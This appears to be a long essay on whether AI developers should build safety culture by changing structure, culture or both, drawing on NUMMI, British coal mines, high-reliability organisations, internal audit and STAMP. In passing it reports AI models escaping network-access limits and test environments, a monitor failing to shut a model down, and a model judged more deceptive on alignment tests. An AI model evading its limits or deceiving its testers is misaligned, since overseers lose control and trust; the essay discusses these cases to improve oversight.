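Structure can also produce a strong culture of the wrong kind. On the railways around Sydney, senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and supervisors questioned drivers who arrived late. Drivers sped to make up time, and an inquiry named this culture of punctuality among the causes of a fatal crash in 1999. An AI developer that judges its teams by release dates already has a structure that shapes how they work, and a new safety rule has to compete with that incentive.

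### The car plant at Fremont

The most famous case comes from a factory in Fremont, California, which General Motors (GM) closed in 1982. More than a fifth of the workers were routinely absent, some sabotaged the cars, and the plant's quality was among the worst in the company. Two years later it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture between GM and Toyota that used Toyota's production system. About 85 per cent of the first workers came from the old plant. Shook, who had helped Toyota train NUMMI's staff, reports in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that absenteeism fell immediately to 2 per cent and that the plant's quality was the best in GM within a year.

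Shook attributes the change largely to how Toyota designed the work, citing mainly its system for stopping the assembly line. A worker who found a problem had to signal for help. A team leader came within the time allowed for the job, about a minute, and decided whether to let the line stop at the next fixed point. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it meant to give them the obligation to do so.

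In 1995, at another American company's plant near Detroit, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part and immediately notice his mistake. The car had already moved on, and there was no team leader nearby to call. Pressing a red button 30 paces away would have stopped the entire line and brought a supervisor whose help the man probably didn't want, so he did nothing. Shook concludes that a company will find it easier to change what people do first, and let their thinking follow, than to start with their thinking. At the invented developer, the engineer who opens a ticket at 2 a.m. is in much the same position as the worker. A rule modelled on NUMMI would require her to raise the alarm and would guarantee that someone senior joined her within minutes.

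But much else changed at Fremont. All the managers were new. Everyone who supervised anyone trained in Japan for at least two weeks, and Japanese trainers made about 400 three-month visits to work beside their American counterparts. The new car was easier to build. The company also promised to lay people off only as a last resort. When sales fell in the late 1980s and several hundred workers had nothing to do, it added to the union contract that before laying anyone off it would take steps such as cutting the plant's hours and managers' bonuses.

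Researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, who worked inside the NUMMI plant from 1989, credited both "a new production system and a foreign culture" (*Cultural Transformation at NUMMI*, MIT Sloan Management Review). NUMMI is good evidence that a company can change how a hostile workforce behaves without replacing it or winning it over first. It is weaker evidence that rules and tools alone are enough, because Toyota gave workers reasons to trust the company from the start.

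An assembly worker with a one-minute job repeats it several hundred times a day, so a new procedure quickly becomes a habit. A researcher may go through a release review twice a year. If belief grows out of repeated action, putting tools and formal structure first should work better at an AI developer for daily tasks, such as launching runs and answering alerts, than for the large decisions that safety frameworks describe.

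### Stages, and whether an organisation can skip them

Two models of how organisations mature put formal controls before the more admirable kinds of culture. Patrick Hudson developed his from a typology by the sociologist Ron Westrum, as Aerossurance's *How To Develop Your Organisation’s Safety Culture* notes. It is a ladder with five steps:

- Pathological: people care mainly about not getting caught.
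- Reactive: the organisation acts after an accident.
- Calculative: it has systems for managing hazards and collects plenty of data.
- Proactive: people look for trouble before it does harm.
- Generative: safety is part of how everyone works.

Formal structure belongs mostly to the middle step. Hudson thought many companies had lacked a systematic way to see gaps in their safety management. Once they had one, they would have to go beyond prescribed rules, until people wanted to be safe even without an obvious reason to worry.

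In *Design of high reliability organizations in health care*, Carroll and Rudolph (2006) propose a sequence of four stages for hospitals: local autonomy, formal controls, open inquiry and deep self-understanding. *Learning From Organizational Experience*, which they wrote with a colleague, describes what people do at each stage. At first, individuals and small groups learn separately, a pattern many AI research teams would recognise in themselves. Under formal controls, people fix problems and comply with rules. They then begin to admit doubt and want to learn, and at the last stage they can skilfully investigate how the whole system produces its failures.

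A reasonable argument for putting formal structure first is that people who have written down how they work can compare an incident with the procedure and ask which was at fault. Baker (2026), who chairs England's health safety investigator, makes a similar point about health care in *Culture follows structure*, saying that an organisation cannot promote learning if nobody is honestly identifying what it needs to learn from. Reason found the same order in organisations with very few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, experienced specialists take over from their superiors when flying gets busy, and he argued that this works only because a disciplined hierarchy already exists. But the organisations he drew on were either military or had many key staff with military backgrounds. They show that discipline and flexibility can coexist, but offer little evidence of how a loosely run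 laboratory would acquire either.

The direct evidence for the stages is thin. Hudson extended an existing typology, drawing on experience mainly in oil and gas and later in commercial aviation. Carroll and Rudolph's learning paper illustrates the model with three case studies from nuclear power and chemicals. Cases chosen as illustrations can show that organisations sometimes develop in this order, but researchers would need to follow many organisations for years, including some that tried open inquiry first, to show that the order is necessary.

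The definitions also don't rule out skipping a stage. Carroll and Rudolph distinguish their four stages by whether people question their own assumptions and whether their learning is improvised or structured. A group could start questioning its assumptions before it had many rules, and researchers seem the most likely to do so because questioning assumptions is part of their job. *High-Reliability Health Care*, which sets out a comparable model for hospitals, rates 14 components separately because a single hospital can have some components at each of four stages. The model has no stage for a hospital that has achieved high reliability, because its creators knew of none. An AI developer might similarly have excellent incident reviews but no rule about who can stop a run, and it would gain little by postponing the reviews until it reached the corresponding stage.

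### Internal audit at an AI developer

Internal audit is the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI developers. Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that it could cover organisational dangers that model tests miss. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes up his argument and sets out how a company might do this. Auditors have been developing their methods since the 1930s, and internal audit is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector.

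The main safeguard is that internal auditors report directly to the board, so the managers whose work they examine do not control what the directors hear. The chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the organisation's largest risks, and the board approves it. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. At the model level, auditors can check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behaviour. At the system level, they can examine what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they can examine the organisation's rules, including who may approve a release, how staff escalate a concern, and who can override a safeguard.

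The researchers judge that auditing the model gives the most direct information about danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay releases, and goes out of date fastest. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings last longest. That makes governance a practical place to begin, although it is also furthest from the model, which is what might do harm. The researchers reached these ratings by reasoning and did not test them by running audits at AI companies.

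A company also has to decide who does the auditing, how often, and what they may see. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an internal head of auditing who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then give each person a different level of access to its secrets. Auditors who see code, logs and test results can reach better conclusions, but each additional person with access is a security risk. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model could be three releases behind. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is about outside auditors, suggests occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks on whatever changes daily.

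Schuett himself expected that audit might slow deployment, that auditors would need rare technical knowledge, and that independence would be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders. The European Code of Practice leaves these difficulties unresolved. It requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage serious risks and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them choose who does the work.

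### Whether rules become paperwork

The usual objection is that people who do not believe in a rule will comply with it only on paper, which Meyer and Rowan described as decoupling. Hospitals that use surgical checklists have been able to find out how often this happens.

Supporters reply that a rule without enforcement is only a small part of a structure. Hopkins mentions signs on his university campus telling cyclists to dismount, which none of them do, without consequence. A serious structure would include people with time to act on reports, someone outside the research team who checks, and an engineer who can stop a run without asking permission. An auditor at the invented developer would check the records of 20 training runs instead of relying on ticked boxes. She would measure how long each alert went unanswered, and when she found that no engineer had ever paused a run, she would ask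 why and tell the board. Baker adds that silence is often "a rational adaptation to the environment". He says the same failures keep recurring in health care after three decades of inquiries that called for cultural change, because the conditions that produce them remain.

This reply is strong, but it becomes impossible to disprove if "structure" means everything that works. Baker's list of structural features in the safest hospitals he inspected includes leaders who ask hard questions and staff who believe that raising a concern will make a difference. Most people would call those habits and beliefs culture.

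Checking also changes what people are willing to reveal. Baker warns that organisations that expect punishment for bad figures learn to make the figures look good, so he would keep a protected space for learning, separate from the process that holds people to account. British Airways did this with flight recorders. Software scanned every flight for unsafe events, and when one was serious, a union representative discussed it with the crew without giving their names to management. An AI developer could handle its training-run records in a similar way.

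After a chapter on how to engineer the parts of a safety culture, Reason conceded that "the mere possession of the ‘engineered’ externals is not enough". He imagined a manager who assumes the company must have a safety culture because it has a reporting system and a fair disciplinary procedure. Reason would ask how many levels separate the head of safety from the chief executive, and whether ambitious people see a safety job as a good career move. He still thought that using and doing lead to believing, especially in technical organisations, but a year later, in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), he wrote only that they "can" do so.

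Audits can also become mere paperwork, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for quality standards to stop them becoming "a checkbox exercise". A good auditor can test somewhat more than the paperwork, for instance by planting a false alert at 2 a.m. and timing the response. But she has nothing to examine when a researcher notices odd behaviour that no detector flagged and decides not to mention it.

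## The case for changing the culture first

No rule can list every oddity that a researcher ought to report, so whether she speaks up depends on what she believes about the danger and how she expects her manager to react. People who would change the culture first think most of a safety process depends on such beliefs and expectations, including the parts that look like plain rules.

### A complaint from the man who drafted the rules

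David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He agrees with other departing staff that developers are not nearly careful enough, but thinks people need "to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi.

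Robinson blames the confidence of people who succeeded by being extremely sure of themselves. He writes that humility does not come naturally to them, and that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", a phrase quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI looks for problems in its systems and improves the safeguards in response, which it calls iterative deployment. The approach has defenders, but Robinson considers it trial and error. He argues in a passage included in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) that it guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable.

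One of Robinson's examples dates from after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards. A model in training got round the limits on its network access, and the monitor alerted staff but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do. That detail comes from a Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Robinson also cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that there was a real risk of irreversibly losing control of AI in the near future. Robinson reasons that if Christiano is right, a developer may not get a second try.

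He wants developers to rely more on people who already know how to run dangerous operations. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He also says developers need new science to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is looking.

WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) transcribes an interview in which Robinson imagines an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight is still safe because other fail-safes protect it. This is an odd example for an argument about culture, since equipment and procedure protect the passengers. Robinson even suggests that government should make such redundancy an expectation. His argument makes most sense as a claim about what a company will pay for. OpenAI could add a second layer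 of checks whenever it liked, but people who expect to fix things as they break see little reason to pay for one in advance.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. These are changes to tools and formal structure, and they don't address the complaint about overconfidence.

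Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed with much of the essay. He called Robinson sober and thoughtful, and said Robinson was right that AI had not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields. But Achiam saw that as the core of the critique. He wrote about practices that had worked for the models of 2025 and were no longer enough. A company could accept that criticism without thinking its culture was broken. Mowshowitz went further than Robinson. He thinks determined people can game any rule, so there is no hope without a strong safety culture. He also thinks even the culture of a well-run airport would be inadequate for AI much more capable than people.

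Robinson is only one witness, and not a technical one. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the engineers' work to the interested public, and Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* notes that he had hired a public relations firm. But *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), made much the same complaint when he resigned in May 2024. People who leave in protest are not representative of the staff, but they include some of those best placed to see how launches went.

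### Why audits turn into box-ticking

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, argued in 2023 that audits, standards and risk analysis help people achieve safety if they already care about it. If they don't, most of these measures become formalities, and the company avoids regulation or makes it useless. On this view, an audit can't make people care about safety. Auditors visit fraudulent companies too, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests.

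The two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both involve companies that set out to deceive. Most researchers at an AI developer are not trying to deceive anyone. They are busy and perhaps unconvinced, and Hopkins's structures are meant for such people. So Manheim also has to show that following a procedure will not lead indifferent people to care. He doubts that it will, because of what AI work lacks.

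A safety culture usually depends on agreement about what the dangers are, and AI researchers disagree about them. It also helps if people are exposed to the danger themselves, as a pilot is aboard an aircraft. Most risks from AI are rare, lie in the future and fall largely on other people. Other industries keep their staff mindful of safety with checklists and exercises for hazards that exist today. Manheim thought few AI risks suited such routines, which would leave developers without the repeated practice that is supposed to make people believe in safety.

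Manheim thought AI had also inherited the wrong habits from universities, where openness was the norm and researchers gave little thought to the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which wanted to move fast and break things. A safety failure stops everything at an airline or a nuclear operator, so even managers who care only about money have to take an interest in safety. He saw no such pressure on AI companies. They were also not hiring people who cared about safety culture, and he doubted that well-meaning managers could build one without such staff.

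Part of Manheim's argument is out of date. In 2026 models broke out of test environments, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and monitors now produce alarms that someone has to answer. Developers therefore have a present danger, a routine to build on, and consequences when safety fails. By Manheim's reasoning, starting with procedures should be easier now than in 2023. His point about hiring holds up better, if Robinson's experience is typical.

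Manheim recommended audits, risk analysis and red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults) as ways to make people think about future dangers. He did not want to postpone audits until everybody cared, and thought an early audit might at least make it widely known that a company was unsafe.

### Being ready to stop

In 2023, Raymond Arnold, a manager at a small non-profit, discussed a technical plan he had heard from several AI safety researchers, in which a developer uses its current models to help make the next, more capable ones safe. Before each step, someone would have to ask whether the next model was safe to run, and stopping indefinitely would have to be a real possibility. Arnold argued that this works only if everyone with any power, including the engineers who do the hardest thinking, sees being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Otherwise, he wrote, the plan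 amounts to building a very powerful AI and causing a catastrophe.

He expected an order to stop to fail in several ways among people who did not accept the reason for it:

- Working slowly is annoying. Staff who don't believe in the risk will get round a procedure or satisfy only its wording, and engineers have met enough pointless security rules to suspect a new one.
- The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would oblige them to abandon a major plan.
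- A pause leaves people without work. They worry about their jobs and press their managers, who put off the decision. Arnold had seen managers delay awkward decisions even when they knew the right answer.
- Researchers who disagree with a pause can take what they know to a rival and carry on there.

Kroll and colleagues point out that movement between companies can also reward caution, because sought-after experts change employers according to how serious a company seems about safety. A company that fails to convince such people, as in Robinson's case, loses staff who would have argued for stopping, and those who remain are on average less worried. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but the pace of work made that nearly impossible.

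Anthropic's later difficulty determining whether its models had crossed a danger threshold supports Arnold's argument. A written threshold cannot settle such a case, so the outcome depends on how worried the decision-makers are and how much delay they will accept.

Arnold thought people at AI developers seemed to rank this work somewhere in their top seven priorities. He wanted it in the top three, alongside excellent researchers and general competence, and argued that a company with ten top priorities has none. Changing a culture takes long attention and repeated correction, and whoever leads the work needs real authority and the chief executive's clear backing. He conceded that he could not argue persuasively for the exact number, which he based on a decade of trying to change cultures himself. He advised founders to stay small until they had a good culture and a plan for keeping it as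 they grew, but it is too late for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to follow that advice. He told large companies to start at once, since a hospital group he had read about needed most of a decade to change its culture.

One reply to Arnold counts against his position. The writer's wife had worked in a high-containment laboratory with dangerous viruses, including the one that causes covid. Her colleagues had advanced degrees, had completed about a month of safety training and an exam, and knew what they were handling. They still put off changing a filter or battery when their protective suits signalled for it, and worked through the night to finish experiments. The writer thought they did so because nothing bad had happened so far. This account is second-hand and concerns one laboratory, but the behaviour resembles that of the drilling crews Hopkins describes, who came to trust a single barrier.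 People who understand a danger do not seem to stay careful for long unless something keeps reminding them of it.

### What people in such a culture do

Writers who want a different culture usually describe it using research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous, complex work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Arnold's notes, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, trace the idea to three original cases: a nuclear power plant, an air traffic control organisation and a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier. Arnold read for a few hours and found no strong lesson for AI companies. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues more firmly that people and AI systems must together function as a high-reliability organisation wherever the risks are high, though it is mainly about organisations that use AI.

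The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected*. AI developers provide examples of most of them, though some are examples of failing to follow the principle.

- **Preoccupation with failure.** People treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, and do not congratulate themselves because nothing broke. One OpenAI team noticed early signs of the trouble that led to the Hugging Face attack, and nobody acted on them.
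- **Reluctance to simplify.** NASA filed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a "tile problem", a matter for maintenance, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Anthropic did better when it declined to read its quick biology tests as a plain yes or no.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** People watch what is happening now, whatever the plan predicted. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview that had not appeared in the earlier review.
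- **Commitment to resilience.** People assume that safeguards will fail and practise recovering. A developer could disable its automatic shutdown in a drill and time how long the staff take to stop a model by hand. OpenAI met that failure without choosing to.
- **Deference to expertise.** The decision goes to whoever knows most, whatever their rank. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim.

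Weick and Sutcliffe add that such an organisation needs an "informed culture", and they use Reason's four parts of safety culture: reporting, just, flexible and learning cultures. Someone who favours changing culture first would reply to Reason that each part depends on trust, which managers cannot simply put in place.

In a reporting culture, people describe their own mistakes. 凤凰网 mentions that Anthropic admitted switching off some of its own protection through a configuration error. The engineer who makes such an error may be the only person who knows about it, and the company needs her to report it within the hour.

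In a just culture, staff know which acts the company will punish. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Achiam accepted that researchers cannot freely disclose technical secrets, but he wrote that the kind of information involved mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had not said enough about it. The researchers' former colleagues may therefore be unable to tell whether the company punished them for being reckless or for being inconvenient, and a prudent person who cannot tell says less, even if the dismissals were fair.

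In a flexible culture, authority moves to the people on the spot, then moves back. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works this way. A learning culture changes how people work after something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Robinson objects that the company learns mainly from damage already done.

### Measuring a culture and changing it

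So far outsiders have mostly measured what developers write. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies they assessed 10 per cent or less for risk culture. Anthropic got half marks because it requires regular training in information security, and xAI got the same for saying it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Neither statement shows whether anyone at these companies would stop a training run.

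The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) surveys its own workforce every year on ten traits from a model by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), such as whether people feel free to raise concerns. An AI developer could run a similar survey within a month. Repeating it would show whether staff perceptions were getting better or worse, but not how people would behave late at night with an expensive training run at stake.

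Changing the answers is harder. Beckel, Yetter and Worthington (2026) looked for research since 2001 on methods that improve each of the ten traits. Their review for the FAA, *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, reports that many efforts to change a safety culture fail, and it found no interventions for two of the traits, a questioning attitude and careful decision-making. An AI developer badly needs both, because its researchers have to doubt reassuring test results and its executives have to decide on incomplete evidence. The review was a targeted search and may have missed studies, but Robinson and Arnold are asking for something that nobody has a well-tested way to produce.

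Beckel and colleagues do describe one success, at an American railway where workers gave each other feedback on unsafe behaviour, the organisation analysed and fixed the hazards they found, and leaders received training. Risky behaviour fell by 80 per cent, derailments and other incidents fell by 81 per cent, and trust between managers and workers improved. The reviewers present this as a change from a culture of punishment to one of blame-free exchange. Hopkins could also claim this success, because the programme consisted largely of new practices. Since these changes were introduced together, we cannot tell from the figures which of them mattered. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2024), in *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, suggest that culture drives how well an organisation manages safety, and that managing safety can in turn help the culture mature.

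Kroll and colleagues collect one finding that supports changing the culture first and another that counts against it. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when others know the person is only playing a part, so a developer should expect little from an official critic who lacks real conviction. But the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold had that conviction and still lacked the power to stop the launch. The culture among the managers may well have been at fault, but if "culture" covers whatever went wrong, the view that culture should change first becomes as hard to disprove as Baker's version of structure.

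Manheim and Robinson both point to hiring as a more direct route. A chief executive who recruits twenty people from airlines and nuclear plants, and promotes some of them, changes the prevailing beliefs in the organisation without having to persuade existing staff. The newcomers could still be outnumbered. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, credits Anthropic with considerable effort to cultivate a safety culture and says it shows in conversation with the technical staff. He has also recently met people there who don't share it and assume the company will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals. These are one commentator's impressions, but they fit Arnold's advice to stay small.

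To show that the effort had worked, its supporters would need better evidence than a survey score. The best evidence would be decisions to give up something valuable for safety when no rule required it. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release counts if managers acted because the results worried them, but it is much weaker evidence if a written threshold required them to cancel. A developer could also record how many near misses staff report themselves, how long researchers wait before telling a colleague about something odd, and what happens to the careers of people who pause a run unnecessarily, although keeping those records would require a procedure. At the invented developer, where everyone on the rota remembers the engineer who spent a week explaining himself, it would be a good sign if someone whose false alarm delayed work by two days were still promoted on time.

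## The case for changing tools and working relations together

If a company has a rule that raising a false alarm won't delay a person's promotion, the rule is meant to change what their colleagues expect. It also depends on the tools, since few companies would keep promoting someone whose bad detector stopped a training run every night. People who take a sociotechnical view of work think most changes involve tools, rules and culture together in this way, so they consider it a mistake to ask which should come first. They think what a tool achieves depends on who uses it, how the company rewards them and whom they can overrule, so a developer should design those things along with the tool.

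### The coal mines

The idea comes from British coal mining. By 1949 the government had nationalised the industry and the mines were getting more machinery, but productivity was not keeping pace. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that absence averaged 20 per cent and men were leaving for the factories even though conditions had improved. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and his colleague Ken Bamforth, a former miner, interviewed twenty miners at length, as well as managers and trainers. They published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* in 1951.

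Under the older "hand-got" method, a small group worked a short stretch of coal and did every job itself. Nobody from outside could supervise it continuously underground, so the group supervised itself, which Trist and Bamforth called "responsible autonomy". The new machines cut coal along a much longer wall. Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, explain that managers then arranged the work around the machines, much as a factory would. The managers gave each man a narrower task and added a layer of supervisors. The men were spread over a long distance and three shifts, and no team saw the whole job. According to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, they lost the close ties of the small groups, quarrelled and blamed one another.

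Bamforth had also found better results in a new seam at his old colliery. The men there worked in groups they had proposed themselves, swapping jobs and shifts, and used more machinery than when coal was dug by hand. Absence was low and output high. The regional coal board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper, because it feared managers would lose control. It also said such groups could never work on a long wall.

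The board was wrong about that. Researchers later found long walls in the Durham coalfield where the men organised themselves in this way, which they called composite working. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared one of these with a conventional long wall at a neighbouring pit, which worked the same seam with the same cutting technology.

| | Conventional | Composite |
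|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 38 men in 14 groups, each with its own pay | 41 men in one group, sharing pay equally |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed because of accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Working time spent on unproductive tasks | 32% | Under 1% |
| Weeks without missing a scheduled cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

One group created most of the unproductive work on the conventional wall for another. The company paid the coal cutters by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the next shift to dig out. The company paid the next shift extra to do this, so those men had little reason to complain.

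This comparison covered only one pair of walls, and Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. They expected the best conventional walls to outperform the worst composite ones. Pay may also explain much of the result, because 42 per cent of what the composite team could earn depended on its total output. Since both walls used the same machines, the comparison shows that the organisation of work matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that a company must change the machines and the organisation together.

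### What joint optimisation means

In the 1960s Trist's colleague Fred Emery gave the approach its central term, joint optimisation, which means choosing tools and working arrangements for how well they perform together, even if neither is the best available by itself. Walker and colleagues add that improving only one of the two, usually the tools, tends to have unplanned effects that harm the whole system.

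A company could run a software project and a staff project at the same time without designing the two together. Suppose a developer wants a program that searches test transcripts for signs of deception before a release, and its reviewers have time to read 400 transcripts. Program A flags 95 of the 100 dangerous transcripts, but it flags 2,000 in all. If the reviewers pick 400 of those at random, they will see about 19 of the dangerous ones. Program B flags only 80 of the dangerous transcripts, but it flags just 400 in all, so the reviewers see all 80.

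If engineers and managers worked separately, the engineers would choose A for its better detection rate, and the managers would hire as many reviewers as the budget allowed. Both projects would meet their targets, but the developer would miss four-fifths of the danger. A would be the better choice with five times as many reviewers, so the developer can't sensibly choose the program and the staffing separately.

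Trist, Higgin and colleagues described a similar imbalance in the mines, where machines prepared the coal faster than men could extract it by hand. They thought this uneven mechanisation prevented the expected gains by damaging working relations. AI developers risk the same imbalance when they automate their tests but leave a few tired people to judge the results.

### Why a manager's decision belongs in the design

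Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, applies this kind of thinking to safety. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, draws on her work (AUC is a common measure of model performance). Leveson starts from the premise that an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. She therefore treats safety as keeping the whole system within safe limits, and an accident as a failure to do so.

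Her method is called STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, from the machine up through its operators and managers to the regulator, and what information comes back. Then they search the diagram for ways a hazard could arise. Ideally they redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. Otherwise they add a control that brings the system back to safety.

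Managers are in the diagram because their decisions change what the system does. If an executive brings a release forward by a week, the tests may still run correctly and reviewers may follow their procedure, but the results will arrive after the decision. An engineer who checked only the tests and the procedure would find nothing wrong.

Safety researchers disagree about whether extra controls help or just add complexity that creates more ways to fail. Leveson argues that a control can help if analysts derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. This is harder at an AI developer than at a chemical plant. The analysts' model may be out of date within months, and an AI system can find a route that they didn't include, as one of OpenAI's did when it got round the limits on its network access. Kroll and colleagues recommend trying STAMP on AI, but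 they leave open whether it will need changes for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

### The disasters behind *Unsafe at any AUC*

Kroll and colleagues list six organisational faults that recur in disasters: underestimating risk, rewarding growth or speed over safety, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and pushing responsibility down to operators. Several of their cases are hard to blame on tools, rules or culture alone.

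Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test correctly showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger its bonds, but its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. A better model would not have helped, because the bank's managers were prepared to change the assumptions to get a different result.

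Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the 737 MAX, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it treats a model's good test results as proof that the model will be safe with new tools and more access.

At Chernobyl, managers put off a safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas. The delay created a dangerous condition that the late shift did not recognise. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues point out that people who watch a machine without controlling it become less alert, so a human backup may offer little protection while still taking the blame.

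Like most lists of disasters, this one leaves out companies that had the same faults but no accident, so it cannot show how much each fault raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also care mainly about harm from AI systems already in use and reject the debate about catastrophe from future ones. Their argument about organisations doesn't depend on that position, because a rushed review can miss either kind of danger.

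Their warning that nobody can install a safety culture follows from the same reasoning. Culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it does not carry them out. A premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, makes it easier to voice doubts. But Kroll and colleagues warn that such an exercise becomes a hazard if people conclude that it has taken care of safety. A developer can still design the training and decide how managers will treat people who follow it.

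### A release review, designed with one team

For an AI developer, the practical form of this view is to work on one process at a time:

1. Choose one process and name the loss it should prevent.
2. Have the people who will use it design the tool, the authority and the training together.
3. Try all three in one team, and keep the existing safeguards running.
4. After the trial, change all three so that they still fit one another.
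5. Extend them to the next team, which may adapt the details.

*The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) lists nine principles by Albert Cherns that help with the details of changing tools and working relations together. For instance, designers should specify no more than is essential, and information should go first to the people who can act on it.

Suppose a developer chooses to examine the review that its coding models go through before release. It wants to avoid releasing a model with a dangerous ability that nobody has examined. Two researchers, a tester, a product manager and the future reviewer spend a week tracing how that could happen. They find that the team often improves a model after the tests have finished, that results reach the reviewer the night before launch, and that only a vice-president can delay a release.

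Their new tool is a report that ties every result to an exact version of the model, and they make the release software reject any other version. They also give the reviewer authority to delay a release for five working days without anyone's consent. They choose five because the tests take three days to repeat. If the tests took three weeks, a five-day delay would be almost useless, and the group would have to allow a longer one or build faster tests. The vice-president can overrule the reviewer but must give written reasons, and the company examines every such case afterwards. The whole group trains by reviewing two past releases, including one in which the tester has planted a fault. The vice-president also practises being told that a launch will be late.

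One of Cherns's principles is that the group that experiences a problem should solve it rather than leave it to supervisors. That suited miners, who were in danger themselves and lost money if they left a mess. The principle needs more care in AI research, because a team that wants to launch its model has weaker reasons to find fault with it. The reviewer should therefore not report to the head of that team.

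The team then uses the new review for three releases. Suppose the reviewer misses a planted fault in the second, and the team finds that researchers had begun to run the tests privately and submit only the best results. The group changes all three parts rather than just telling the researchers to stop. The software now records every run, the five days start only when the record is complete, and the training includes a case in which an early failure was the important clue.

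Researchers may see the new record as surveillance. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' groups kept their independence after new pay systems and machines arrived, but lost it when full automation let managers watch the work. So the developer might show researchers their own record and give them a day to explain it before the reviewer sees it.

The company could recognise a wrong design by how people spend their time. Reviewers would chase missing results, because the team gains nothing by supplying them, just as the coal cutters gained nothing by leaving a clean face. People would settle the decision in private messages before the meeting. The reviewer might never use her five days, even when someone had planted a fault for her to find. The company should then ask whether the report obscured the fault or she saw it and kept quiet, because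 the two problems need different fixes.

Insiders may not notice any of this. At the conventional mine in Durham, managers had recommended the wall to the researchers as "very normal and well established". A developer should therefore measure its existing review before the trial starts, so that it can compare the new one with it.

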